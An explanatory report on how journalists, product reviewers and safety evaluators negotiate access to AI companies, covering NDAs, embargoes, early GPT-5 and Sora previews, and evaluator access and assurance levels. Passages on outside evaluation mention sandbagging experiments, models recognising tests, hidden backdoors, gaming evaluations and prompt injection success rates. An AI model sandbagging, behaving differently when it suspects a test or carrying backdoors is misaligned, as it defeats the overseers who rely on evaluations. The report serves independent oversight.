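Negotiations often continue after a visit or interview, when a press officer may ask to see the draft, approve the quotations or move a remark onto background. The Verge doesn't let subjects review stories before publication. A reporter can check a technical fact without sending the draft, for example by reading one sentence over the phone and asking whether it is accurate. This lets the company correct an error without giving it a chance to soften the conclusion.

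Reporters are not bound by conditions they never accepted. In 2019 YouTube declined to punish a commentator who had repeatedly harassed a journalist, and sent Gizmodo an explanation marked as background and fine to paraphrase. The reporter, Tom McKay, had not agreed to those terms, so he published it in full. Patel instead responded to YouTube's refusal to speak on the record by ignoring the explanation. McKay's approach seems more useful because it showed readers the company's reasoning, but it may also make a press office less willing to write to him again.

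Companies can also use background statements against other journalists. After the newsroom Reveal reported on rising injury rates in Amazon's warehouses, Amazon emailed a group of reporters a rebuttal with a background section that called Reveal an advocacy organisation. Reveal's managing editor posted screenshots of the email and answered it publicly.

A request for comment also warns the company that a story is coming. Merchant asked Amazon about its stalled clean-energy commitments and heard nothing until the article ran. Amazon then announced two clean-energy projects and offered to discuss them on background. He suspected the company had used his request to prepare, but he refused the call and couldn't confirm it. Reporters still have to ask, since an article that gives its subject no chance to reply is less fair and more likely to be wrong. A clear deadline limits how long the company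 can stall.

### Karen Hao and OpenAI

There is little public evidence on how AI companies treat reporters. Most of it consists of single incidents at OpenAI, which can't show how often AI companies demand NDAs, refuse interviews or ban recording. In the best-documented case, Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's offices in 2019 while reporting a profile for MIT Technology Review.

The profile appeared in February 2020 and described a gap between OpenAI's public ideals and how it worked in private. Hao drew on her visit and on nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees and other people who knew the company or the field. Many insisted on anonymity because they weren't authorised to speak or feared retaliation. So although OpenAI had let her visit, its restrictions on staff still limited what she could learn officially.

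After Hao published her profile, OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years, according to a review in The Nation (2025). While she was writing her book *Empire of AI*, the company's communications team invited her to interview employees at the headquarters and then withdrew the invitation. The refusal looks like punishment for the profile, although the timing doesn't prove it.

Hao wrote the book anyway. She interviewed around 260 people and used correspondence and other documents, according to Wikipedia's *Empire of AI* page. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI never responded to the book. Shortly before it came out, though, Altman recommended in a post two of the three books about him, the two in which he had participated.

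It is unclear whether the two books written with Altman's help are more reliable than Hao's. He could correct their mistakes and describe events that nobody else saw, but he also had a chance to influence them. Hao avoided that influence but lacked his account. The number of interviews Hao conducted doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it does show that OpenAI couldn't prevent a detailed book by denying its author access.

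Some reporters have focused on a company's workers. For their 2015 investigation of working conditions at Amazon, Jodi Kantor and David Streitfeld of the New York Times spent over six months interviewing more than 100 current and former employees. Streitfeld searched LinkedIn for hours to find people. CJR reported in 2020 that Casey Newton, who covered Facebook, still talked to its executives but had turned his attention to the treatment of low-level employees and contractors.

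This kind of reporting takes time that few newsrooms have, and it moves much of the legal risk from the reporter to her sources. A reporter who declines an NDA is free to publish, but the former employee she calls may have signed one years ago. Losing official access also does more harm to a journalist who covers the company every day, and may need a reply by the afternoon, than to an author who can manage without its press office for three years.

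### What the US military asked of embedded reporters

The rules that the US military wrote for reporters before the 2003 invasion of Iraq were in some ways more permissive than a visitor's NDA, even though armies usually have stronger reasons for secrecy than AI companies do. A careless article can get soldiers killed within hours. Reporters could "embed" with a unit, living and traveling with it for weeks or months. They first had to sign ground rules and an agreement not to sue if they were harmed.

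The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance (PAG) on Embedding Media* (2003) lists 14 categories of information that reporters could publish and 19 that they couldn't. It says the rules are not meant to prevent the release of "derogatory, embarrassing, negative or uncomplimentary information". Officers had to ask why they should not release a fact, rather than why they should, and to decide within minutes if possible.

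There was no general review of articles. Commanders protected secrets mainly by telling reporters in advance what was sensitive. If a story would expose a reporter to secrets that a briefing couldn't protect, the commander could offer access in return for a security review. The reporter could refuse but might then not get the access, so the choice was only partly voluntary.

In the review, officers could not make editorial changes and could only ask the reporter to remove or delay sensitive or classified information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Do Embedded Reporters Sign Non-Disclosure Agreements?* describes asking the Pentagon for the NDA that embedded reporters supposedly signed to see classified material. The Pentagon replied that no such NDA existed.

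An AI company could adapt most of these rules for a press visit. The right-hand column below is a suggestion, not a description of any company's practice.

| Rule for embedded reporters, 2003 | Possible rule for a visit to an AI company |
|---|---|
| Interviews with service members are on the record | Staff speak on the record unless the reporter agrees otherwise |
| Reporters may publish approximate troop numbers, but not exact ones for smaller units | Reporters may publish the rough size of a computing cluster, but not its layout |
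| Embargoes protect only operational security, and end when the danger has passed | An embargo on a security flaw ends when the company fixes it |
| Commanders explain in advance what is sensitive | Staff point out secret screens and documents before the tour |
| News organisations choose which reporter fills their place | The company invites an outlet and doesn't pick the reporter |
| A higher office settles disputes quickly, while the story is still news | A named executive answers disputes the same day |

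The last two rules would probably help most. If OpenAI had invited MIT Technology Review and let its editors choose the reporter, the company would have found it harder to exclude Hao without excluding the magazine.

Reporters embedded with military units depended on the soldiers for food, transport and protection, and couldn't use their own vehicles. That made it hard to see the war from anywhere else, and presumably hard to write harshly about the unit. A reporter who spends three days in a company's office depends on the company far less.

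The Pentagon has since become much stricter. In October 2025, The New York Times and other outlets gave up their places in the building rather than accept new restrictions from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and a press corps approved by the department replaced them. Noveck (2026), in *Judge orders Pentagon to lift policy...*, recounts what followed. The Times sued, and a federal judge struck down the restrictions in March 2026. The department then required official escorts for journalists, and at the end of June the same judge also temporarily blocked that rule for the Times.

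Within weeks, the Pentagon was again requiring journalists to have escorts. Singh (2026), in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*, reports that an appeals court let the requirement stand in July while the case continued. The Times can argue that the Pentagon is violating the First Amendment, but Hao had no similar claim when OpenAI withdrew its invitation, because the amendment restrains the government and not private companies.

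## Reviewing a product before its release

A product reviewer with early access can test the product herself, sometimes for weeks, which should make her harder to mislead than a journalist who visits the company and mostly sees what its staff choose to show her. In return, she accepts the company's timetable and often an NDA. She also can't be sure customers will get the version she tried.

### How a preview works

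The company first chooses whom to invite. OpenAI invited five developers to a filmed preview of its GPT-5 model in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* mentions feedback on that later model from nearly 200 "trusted early-access partners", although many were probably businesses with no plans to publish a review.

The company then gives the reviewer access to the product. Unlike a phone, an AI model normally stays on the developer's servers, and the reviewer uses it over the internet. The developer can therefore cut off access suddenly or replace the model without the reviewer noticing. It often has a good reason to make changes, since a preview model is unfinished and the company wants feedback to improve it. But the review may then describe a different version from the one customers get.

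The company also sets an embargo, usually until the launch. Invited reviewers can then publish long, polished articles while everyone else is only starting to test. When early users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 all began posting at once in June 2026, mtslive's *The Sol Also Rises* compared it to "the eerie coordination of an NDA being lifted".

A company might break the law by banning bad reviews outright, but it has little need for a ban if it can invite reviewers who already like its products.

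### GPT-5 in August 2025

The GPT-5 preview is unusually well documented because one reviewer described the terms publicly. Willison (2025), an independent software developer who has blogged since 2002, went to OpenAI's headquarters for a "preview event" about two weeks before the launch. He apparently signed the NDA and the video release without knowing which product he would see, because he writes that he suspected it might be GPT-5.

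The other guests were Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang. OpenAI asked the group to spend a couple of paid hours experimenting with the model while a professional camera crew filmed them, and the video was on YouTube by launch day. Willison also had about two weeks' access and used GPT-5 for his everyday work.

In *About me*, Willison calls the payment an exception to his practice of taking no money from companies that sell language models. He says OpenAI asked for no control beyond the embargo over what he wrote afterwards. He doesn't say how much it paid him.

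In *GPT-5*, published on launch day, Willison (2025) called the model his "new favorite model", though not a dramatic leap. He also reported that it failed to sort a table of prices and that OpenAI's published results showed it was still vulnerable to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded more than half the time.

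Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* reported that all the early reviewers were pleased, though none quite said that GPT-5 had totally changed how they worked. The team at Every, a media company that covers AI, was slightly less impressed. Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, found that GPT-5 sometimes made things up about a photographed passage from a novel unless he told it to think longer.

Many customers had a much worse first day with GPT-5 than the early reviewers did. ChatGPT used an automatic switch to send each question to either a faster or a more thorough GPT-5 model, and the switch broke for part of launch day. Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, in an announcement that Willison (2025) reposted.

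Users were also angry that OpenAI had removed older models without warning, especially GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some had grown attached to it and that Altman promised within days to bring it back. Willison apparently hadn't expected the removal either, despite his two weeks of access, since he called it a "surprise" in the title of a post the next day.

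Browne faced accusations of being a shill after he praised GPT-5. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he responded with a video saying that the released GPT-5 was not the version he had tested.

Willison also qualified his review. He had written that he hadn't spotted a single hallucination, meaning a confident false statement about the real world. After readers objected, he added that he instinctively avoids the kinds of prompt that cause hallucinations. Later that month he wrote that OpenAI had changed the preview models several times during his two weeks of testing, which made it harder for him to judge the version it launched.

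The switch seems to have been an ordinary launch-day fault, and none of this shows that OpenAI meant to give reviewers a better model than customers. But the reviewers could describe the models they used accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of what ChatGPT would be like that day.

### GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026

Staff at Every used Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, for about a month during the preview, but lost access at the end of June while the US government reviewed the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was limiting the preview to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were.

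*Vibe Check* (Parrott, 2026), Every's review of Sol, appeared on 8 July, a day before the model's public release. The headline called Sol the team's favourite model to collaborate with, but Sol scored 56 out of 100 on Every's test of senior engineering work, against 90 for Anthropic's Fable, and came last of six models on a writing test. Late in the testing, Every's head of operations caught Sol making a serious calculation error, which shook her trust in it. She might well have missed the error if she had used the model for only two days.

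At the end of its article, Every disclosed that OpenAI had provided early access and had no input on the review. This disclosure is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether Every signed an NDA or whether OpenAI changed the model during the month.

Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported limited independent review and said many of the most enthusiastic early reviews came from OpenAI's own employees. Browne, again among the early testers, praised Sol's ability to operate a computer. The investor Matt Shumer called Sol an amazing model but thought Fable was better at almost every task he tried.

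### The Sora protest of November 2024

Some testers have objected to the terms. In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, let the public use it through a page on the website Hugging Face. They shared their access, not the model's weights, so OpenAI could still cut off that access.

In *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, the open letter that accompanied the leak, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as early testers and creative partners. They felt the company was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was useful to artists. Hundreds of people were testing the tool unpaid, and a competition would pick a few to have their films screened. They complained that the OpenAI team had to approve every output before an artist could share it.

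That last rule is stricter than anything Willison reported about GPT-5. It would let OpenAI hide poor videos, so if an artist made 100 and 90 were bad, the public might see only the ten good ones. OpenAI may have wanted the rule in order to catch harmful videos from an unfinished tool.

OpenAI suspended access for all the artists after about three hours. By then the public had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024). *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a spokesperson who said participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". The spokesperson added that hundreds of artists had helped OpenAI decide which features and safeguards to work on.

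The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that OpenAI said artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private. This seems to conflict with a rule about approving outputs, unless OpenAI counted unapproved videos as confidential.

### How previews can bias coverage

An altered product is the best-supported problem in these cases, because both Browne and Willison described it themselves. Readers may need to know more than the product's name. Ethan Mollick, an academic who often reviews AI models, pointed out that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst (quoted in Willison 2025). GPT-5 ranked first in an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on its high setting, but below the older GPT-4.1 on its minimal setting.

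There is also good evidence that short testing time is a problem. Platformer's columnist called launch day the worst day to review a model, and had needed months to decide that OpenAI's earlier model o3 was the best for most of his purposes. Early access helps, because a reviewer without it has only hours to test a model before readers want a verdict.

Whether gratitude affects reviews is mostly conjecture. Birchtree's blogger thought that taking part in OpenAI's launch had made Browne more enthusiastic, and admitted feeling the same effect at a technology conference. Browne denied it, and nobody can know what he would have written without the invitation. The Sora artists also got free access, and some of them attacked the company anyway. Reviewers can be just as enthusiastic without favours. Willison (2026) had no early access to Claude Fable 5 and still called it "something of a beast"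 after about five and a half hours.

The hope of future invitations could plausibly influence reviewers, but there is little evidence that it does. Elwes wrote that the Sora protesters had given up any part in future OpenAI initiatives, but leaking a tool is a much bigger offence than writing a bad review. OpenAI gave Every access to GPT-5.6 after Every's less enthusiastic review of GPT-5, and Browne got early access again after saying that the released GPT-5 differed from the version he had tested. Mild criticism evidently didn't end their access, but other reviewers may still fear losing theirs.

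Companies choose their reviewers, but outsiders can't see whom they passed over. The evidence that they favour fans is only suggestive. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose enthusiastic early review of GPT-5 appears in thezvi's roundup *GPT-5s Are Alive*, already thought highly of o3. The Sora artists wrote that they probably wouldn't have been invited if they had opposed AI as an artistic tool.

Companies also give the same people early access repeatedly. Mollick had early access to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable, and ndurner's *GPT 5.6 release* lists him among those who previewed GPT-5.6. This may simply be because companies invite heavy users, who know how to test a model but also tend to like the product.

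### A hypothetical example of selection

Suppose 20 honest reviewers are qualified to review a new model, and after testing it ten would recommend it and ten wouldn't. The company invites five of them, including four who would recommend it. On launch day 80% of the reviews are favourable, although nobody told the reviewers what to write and only half of the 20 would recommend the model.

Of the 15 people the company didn't invite, six like the model and nine don't, so only 40% of their reviews will be favourable. Once they have all published, the overall figure falls to 50%, but many customers may have paid for the model by then.

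A reader can't tell from a single launch whether the company picked fans. If the 20 reviewers were evenly split on the model and the company drew five names at random, at least four of the five would like the model about 15% of the time. With the same even split each time, this would happen at three launches in a row only about once in 290 tries. Even then, the company may not have picked fans, because the models may have been so good that most of the 20 liked them. To check, a reader needs to see what the uninvited reviewers thought.

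### What a reviewer should disclose

Willison began publishing a list of his financial interests because he considers his credibility one of his most valuable assets (*6 posts tagged “disclosures”*, 2025). He says that Nvidia lent or gave him a preview computer but no cash. Nvidia set an embargo but did not ask for any say in the review. Microsoft paid for his flight, hotel and some dinners for a preview of a coding tool, but did not pay him for his time.

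Personal relationships are worth disclosing as well as payments. Platformer's columnist opened his articles on GPT-5 by saying that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Mollick wrote at the end of *Sign of the future*, his review of GPT-5.5 on One Useful Thing, that he takes no money from AI labs and that OpenAI hadn't seen the post in advance.

| What to disclose | What to include | How a reader can use it |
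|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Fees, travel, equipment, free credits, and any work for the company or a rival | Look for similar conclusions from someone with no such tie |
| What the reviewer signed | Any NDA, embargo, video release or publication approval | Treat missing criticism as weak evidence if the company could block it |
| Which version | The exact model, its settings, the dates of access and any known changes | Check whether the public product is the same |
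| How long | Days of access and roughly how many hours of use | Discount claims about reliability after only a few hours |

A good disclosure can be short. A reviewer might write: "I used the model for about 30 hours between 2 and 10 June, on its highest setting. The company gave me free access and paid for my flight. I signed an NDA that ended at launch, and nobody at the company saw this review. They updated the model twice while I had it, and I haven't tried the public version." An NDA may cover even the existence of the reviewer's talks with the company, so before signing, she should get permission to publish the terms.

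A preview is fairly good evidence of what a product can do, but weaker evidence of how well it will work for an ordinary customer. Faults that an invited reviewer reports deserve extra weight, because any gratitude or hope of another invitation would have pushed her to play them down. Someone deciding whether to pay for a product can often wait a week, until uninvited reviewers have tested it and the invited ones have tried the public version.

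## Arranging access for an outside safety evaluation

A safety evaluator needs to settle her access terms before she runs any tests, because she often has to check claims about what a model could do if its safeguards failed, or how it behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Ordinary use of the finished model reveals little about either, though a week of it can teach a product reviewer a lot.

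### What to settle before testing

The first thing to settle is which version of the model the evaluator will test. Developers often supply a checkpoint, which is a copy saved during training, and keep changing the model afterwards. An evaluator can't check any claim about the product customers use unless she can match her copy to the released one. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer has a commercial incentive to submit one version for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. A developer could still lie about which version it supplied, but it would be making a specific claim that someone could later disprove.

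The evaluator also has to ask about safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and usually add filters that block some questions and answers. If she tests only this protected model, she may learn that it won't explain how to make a pathogen, but not whether it could. To check a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, she needs a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, with the filters off. She also needs the protected version if the company claims that its safeguards work.

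Access to the model's raw reasoning also matters, because an evaluator who can't read it has little chance of checking whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. OpenAI describes an experiment on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might mean losing some abilities or not being released. Reassuringly, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, against 0% of the comparison samples.

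Evaluators need to look inside the model to check some claims. Log-probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each next word is, help them estimate how often the model would give a dangerous answer without having to ask it thousands of times. Fine-tuning, or further training on material the evaluators choose, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (a separate paper from the one on internal deployments) that questioning alone has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. A model's outputs alone are therefore weak evidence for a company's claim that it has no backdoors.

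Internal documents help an evaluator interpret what she finds. GPT-4 once impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a computer language for diagrams, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that its training data may have included many similar drawings. Without information about the training data, she can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or adapted one it had seen. She also needs the company's own test results, because its staff may have found dangers that she missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Interviews with staff let her check other claims, such as that the company followed its own rules when it approved a release.

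A short evaluation can show that a danger exists but does little to support a claim that none does. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with EU law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, longer access ties up the company's staff and may delay the launch.

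An evaluator needs enough queries to detect rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help at random, on average once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator limited to 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. She would need about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%.

An outside evaluator also needs enough computing power for long tasks. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models tried to attack a simulated computer network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A company can't use a result like that to claim it has found the limit of what its model can do.

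Finally, the evaluator should settle who will see her tests, because if the developer trained a model on them, it could no longer use that model's scores as evidence of safety.

### Three levels of access

Companies and evaluators have no common way to describe these terms, so a company that says it "gave outsiders access" could mean almost anything. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

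- Access Level 1, or "black-box" access with minimal information. The evaluator can question the model, including earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read its reasoning, and switch the filters on and off. The company shares the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), the sensitive topics in the training data, a description of its safeguards and how well they perform, and brief statements about its own test results. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days.
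- Access Level 2, or "grey-box" access with substantial information. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model on any material, adjust how it picks its words, and see log-probabilities and the filters' response to each prompt. The company explains its own testing methods in detail. The minimum is still 20 business days.
- Access Level 3, or "white-box" access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can also inspect the model's internal calculations, retrain it towards a goal she defines, and test the filters separately. The company shares a detailed breakdown of its training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and its rules on which employees can reach the model. She gets more than 20 business days.

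They suggest Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and Level 2 for a model significantly more capable than the last. Level 3 would suit a very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

The EU code requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues read Level 1 as the minimum, though they acknowledge that the code could be read differently. They think companies could offer Level 2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model (one whose weights the company keeps private).

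Extra access of one kind only partly makes up for limits on another. Log-probabilities give firmer results from fewer queries, which helps when time is short. But an evaluator with one week can't do much with a thousand pages of internal reports, and a backdoor would still be hard to find from outputs alone, even with the complete training data.

### Four levels of assurance

The access levels describe what an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusion. The higher AALs also cover the whole company, including models it hasn't announced.

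| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; questions to several versions of one system, its reasoning, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
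| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff across departments | Sloppy safety practices; cherry-picked test results | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full view of all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
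| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, such as hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; tampering in the hardware supply chain |

The biggest practical difference is between the first two rows. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model examined is the one customers use. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where inspectors assume the other side may cheat. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety.

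They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though these figures are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, but expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (the most capable systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

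Readers can apply the table to any announcement that outside experts tested a model. If the company doesn't say how long the experts had or what they could see, it is safest to assume AAL-1 at best.

### What companies have granted

For its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected details of outside testing from company documents and a survey that some companies answered.

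| Company and model | Outside evaluators | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not stated | Pre-release snapshots |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters |
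| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Model with filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – |

(A base model is one that has not yet had the training that makes it a polite assistant.)

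None of these answers mentions fine-tuning or access to the model's internals, so nobody reported model access beyond Level 1. The times are the longest any evaluator got, and others may have had less. Even OpenAI's longest, three weeks, falls short of the EU code's 20 business days.

xAI's answer needs more caution. Charnock and colleagues concluded that no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, and xAI's five weeks would contradict that. But xAI didn't name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them. In its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. If xAI did grant five weeks, the long access evidently didn't make up for its other shortcomings.

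An outside evaluation that ends after employees have started using a model comes too late to check beforehand whether internal use is safe. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5 finished after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff, while xAI and Z.ai said theirs finished before. At Google DeepMind, outside testers chose their own methods, but the company's experts rated how harmful the outputs were and wrote the reports.

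OpenAI has published more about its arrangements than the survey asked for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is largely consistent with the company's answers in the index, but omits how long testers had with GPT-5. Evaluators normally get a model that OpenAI intends to release. They get deeper access when the question requires it, and OpenAI apparently decides when it does. For GPT-5, groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

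The same account describes two kinds of work that the index hardly covers. In one, biology experts used a helpful-only model to work through scenarios of their own, then scored how much the model would help a novice. In the other, assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to see what a criminal might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results. It changed the process in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. This seems a sensible way to find flaws in a method, but the assessors depended on records that OpenAI supplied.

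Access seems to have improved since then. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance out of its models. It asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because the software around a model can change its score. This makes evaluators less likely to underestimate a model, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over the method.

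### The security objection

Companies' main argument against deeper access is that it could help someone steal or misuse the model. The most detailed analysis comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts, with support from Google, and rated how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. "High" means an attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The table shows some of their ratings.

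| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

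The ratings support part of the companies' case. An evaluator who can read a model's weights could help someone steal it, and even log-probabilities can reveal details of its design. But querying a model is also rated "high" for the risk of bypassing safeguards, and companies already sell this access to the public.

The ratings measure what an attacker could do with the access, not how often evaluators leak anything. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and many of their examples of real incidents don't involve evaluations. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the files for its LLaMA model and someone posted them all, including the weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An evaluator who uses a model on the company's own servers has no such files to post.

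The most important technical answer to the objection is for the company to keep the weights while the evaluator works through a controlled connection or in a room at the company's offices. Hurel and colleagues also recommend hardware security keys and passwords that expire automatically when the evaluation ends. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the evaluation team, on site and under a stricter NDA.

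The risk of letting an evaluator fine-tune a model depends heavily on these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in Level 2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues count it as changing the model's internals, which they consider the riskiest kind of access. They disagree less than it seems, because if the evaluator changes only an isolated copy, customers never use the altered model and the company can delete it afterwards.

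Contracts cover what technical controls can't. The evaluator can promise to destroy data when the work ends, report any security breach, and tell the developer within a set number of hours if she discovers a dangerous ability. In return, the developer can promise not to penalize her for good-faith research. An NDA gives the developer a reasonable remedy if someone leaks a document, but it can't recover stolen weights, so technical controls matter far more for protecting weights.

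### Why the evaluator needs privacy too

Security measures usually protect the developer from the evaluator, but Bucknall and colleagues argue that the evaluator needs protection as well. They describe a "mutual privacy problem," in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator wants to know how the company built the model, and the company wants to check that she is staying within the agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch her work, which exposes her tests.

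A developer that sees the tests might train on them by accident, and knowing only the scoring method may be enough to game an evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars used steering-wheel position, speed and other clues to recognise an official emissions test and switch to a cleaner mode. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test this way, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout.

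Some evaluators already withhold test material from the companies whose models they test. The creators of ARC-AGI, a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private puzzles off the company's servers.

Companies usually promise zero data retention, meaning they won't store what the evaluator sends or receives. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai described something like this in the 2025 index. OpenAI offered it on request, where technically feasible. The EU code also forbids signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' tests without permission. But Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator can verify such a promise, because the company runs the servers.

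Zero retention also conflicts with the security advice. Hurel and colleagues recommend that, to prevent theft, developers and evaluators log and review sessions, and that developers check queries for suspicious patterns. A company can't review transcripts it has promised not to keep. The two sides could compromise by recording only the time and volume of queries, or by having a neutral third party hold the full logs and open them only in response to a specific suspicion. Bucknall and colleagues suggest roughly this kind of intermediary, though they expect companies to dislike giving up control.

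Secure enclaves may eventually help, because these protected areas of a chip can run a test without showing the model to the evaluator or the test to the developer. Brundage and colleagues report a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it has so far covered only small systems that no customers use.

Developers have a reasonable case for seeing more of the evaluation. After an early evaluation by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could instead give the evaluator more information about the model. The evaluator might waste some time rediscovering what the company's staff already know, but her results would be more independent. She could also share her general approach at the start and hold back the exact questions.

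### Researchers without an invitation

Many researchers never negotiate access terms. They use the same public products as customers, after release and under the same terms of service. The products' safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and query limits can leave too few results for a firm conclusion.

Outside evaluators' work can look like misuse. A researcher who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, to see whether it refuses, sends the same message as someone who wants to make one. The company may ban her account, which ends the study and anything else she was doing on that service. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk legal threats as well as lost access. A cautious researcher might therefore avoid the tests that would expose the worst failures.

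In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account closures. A promise not to sue wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't restore a closed account. Since a criminal can claim to be a researcher, a company could let universities vouch for people in advance, or give anyone it bans a quick appeal.

Companies have since tried vetting researchers. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of security researchers and gives approved ones more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues point out that it covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help someone studying, say, how a chatbot responds to suicidal users. In May 2026 they found no shared international standard for outside access, and they still recommended including safe-harbour provisions in contracts. But those provisions protect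 only evaluators who have a contract. Uninvited researchers need the same promise in the public terms of service, which a company can usually rewrite.

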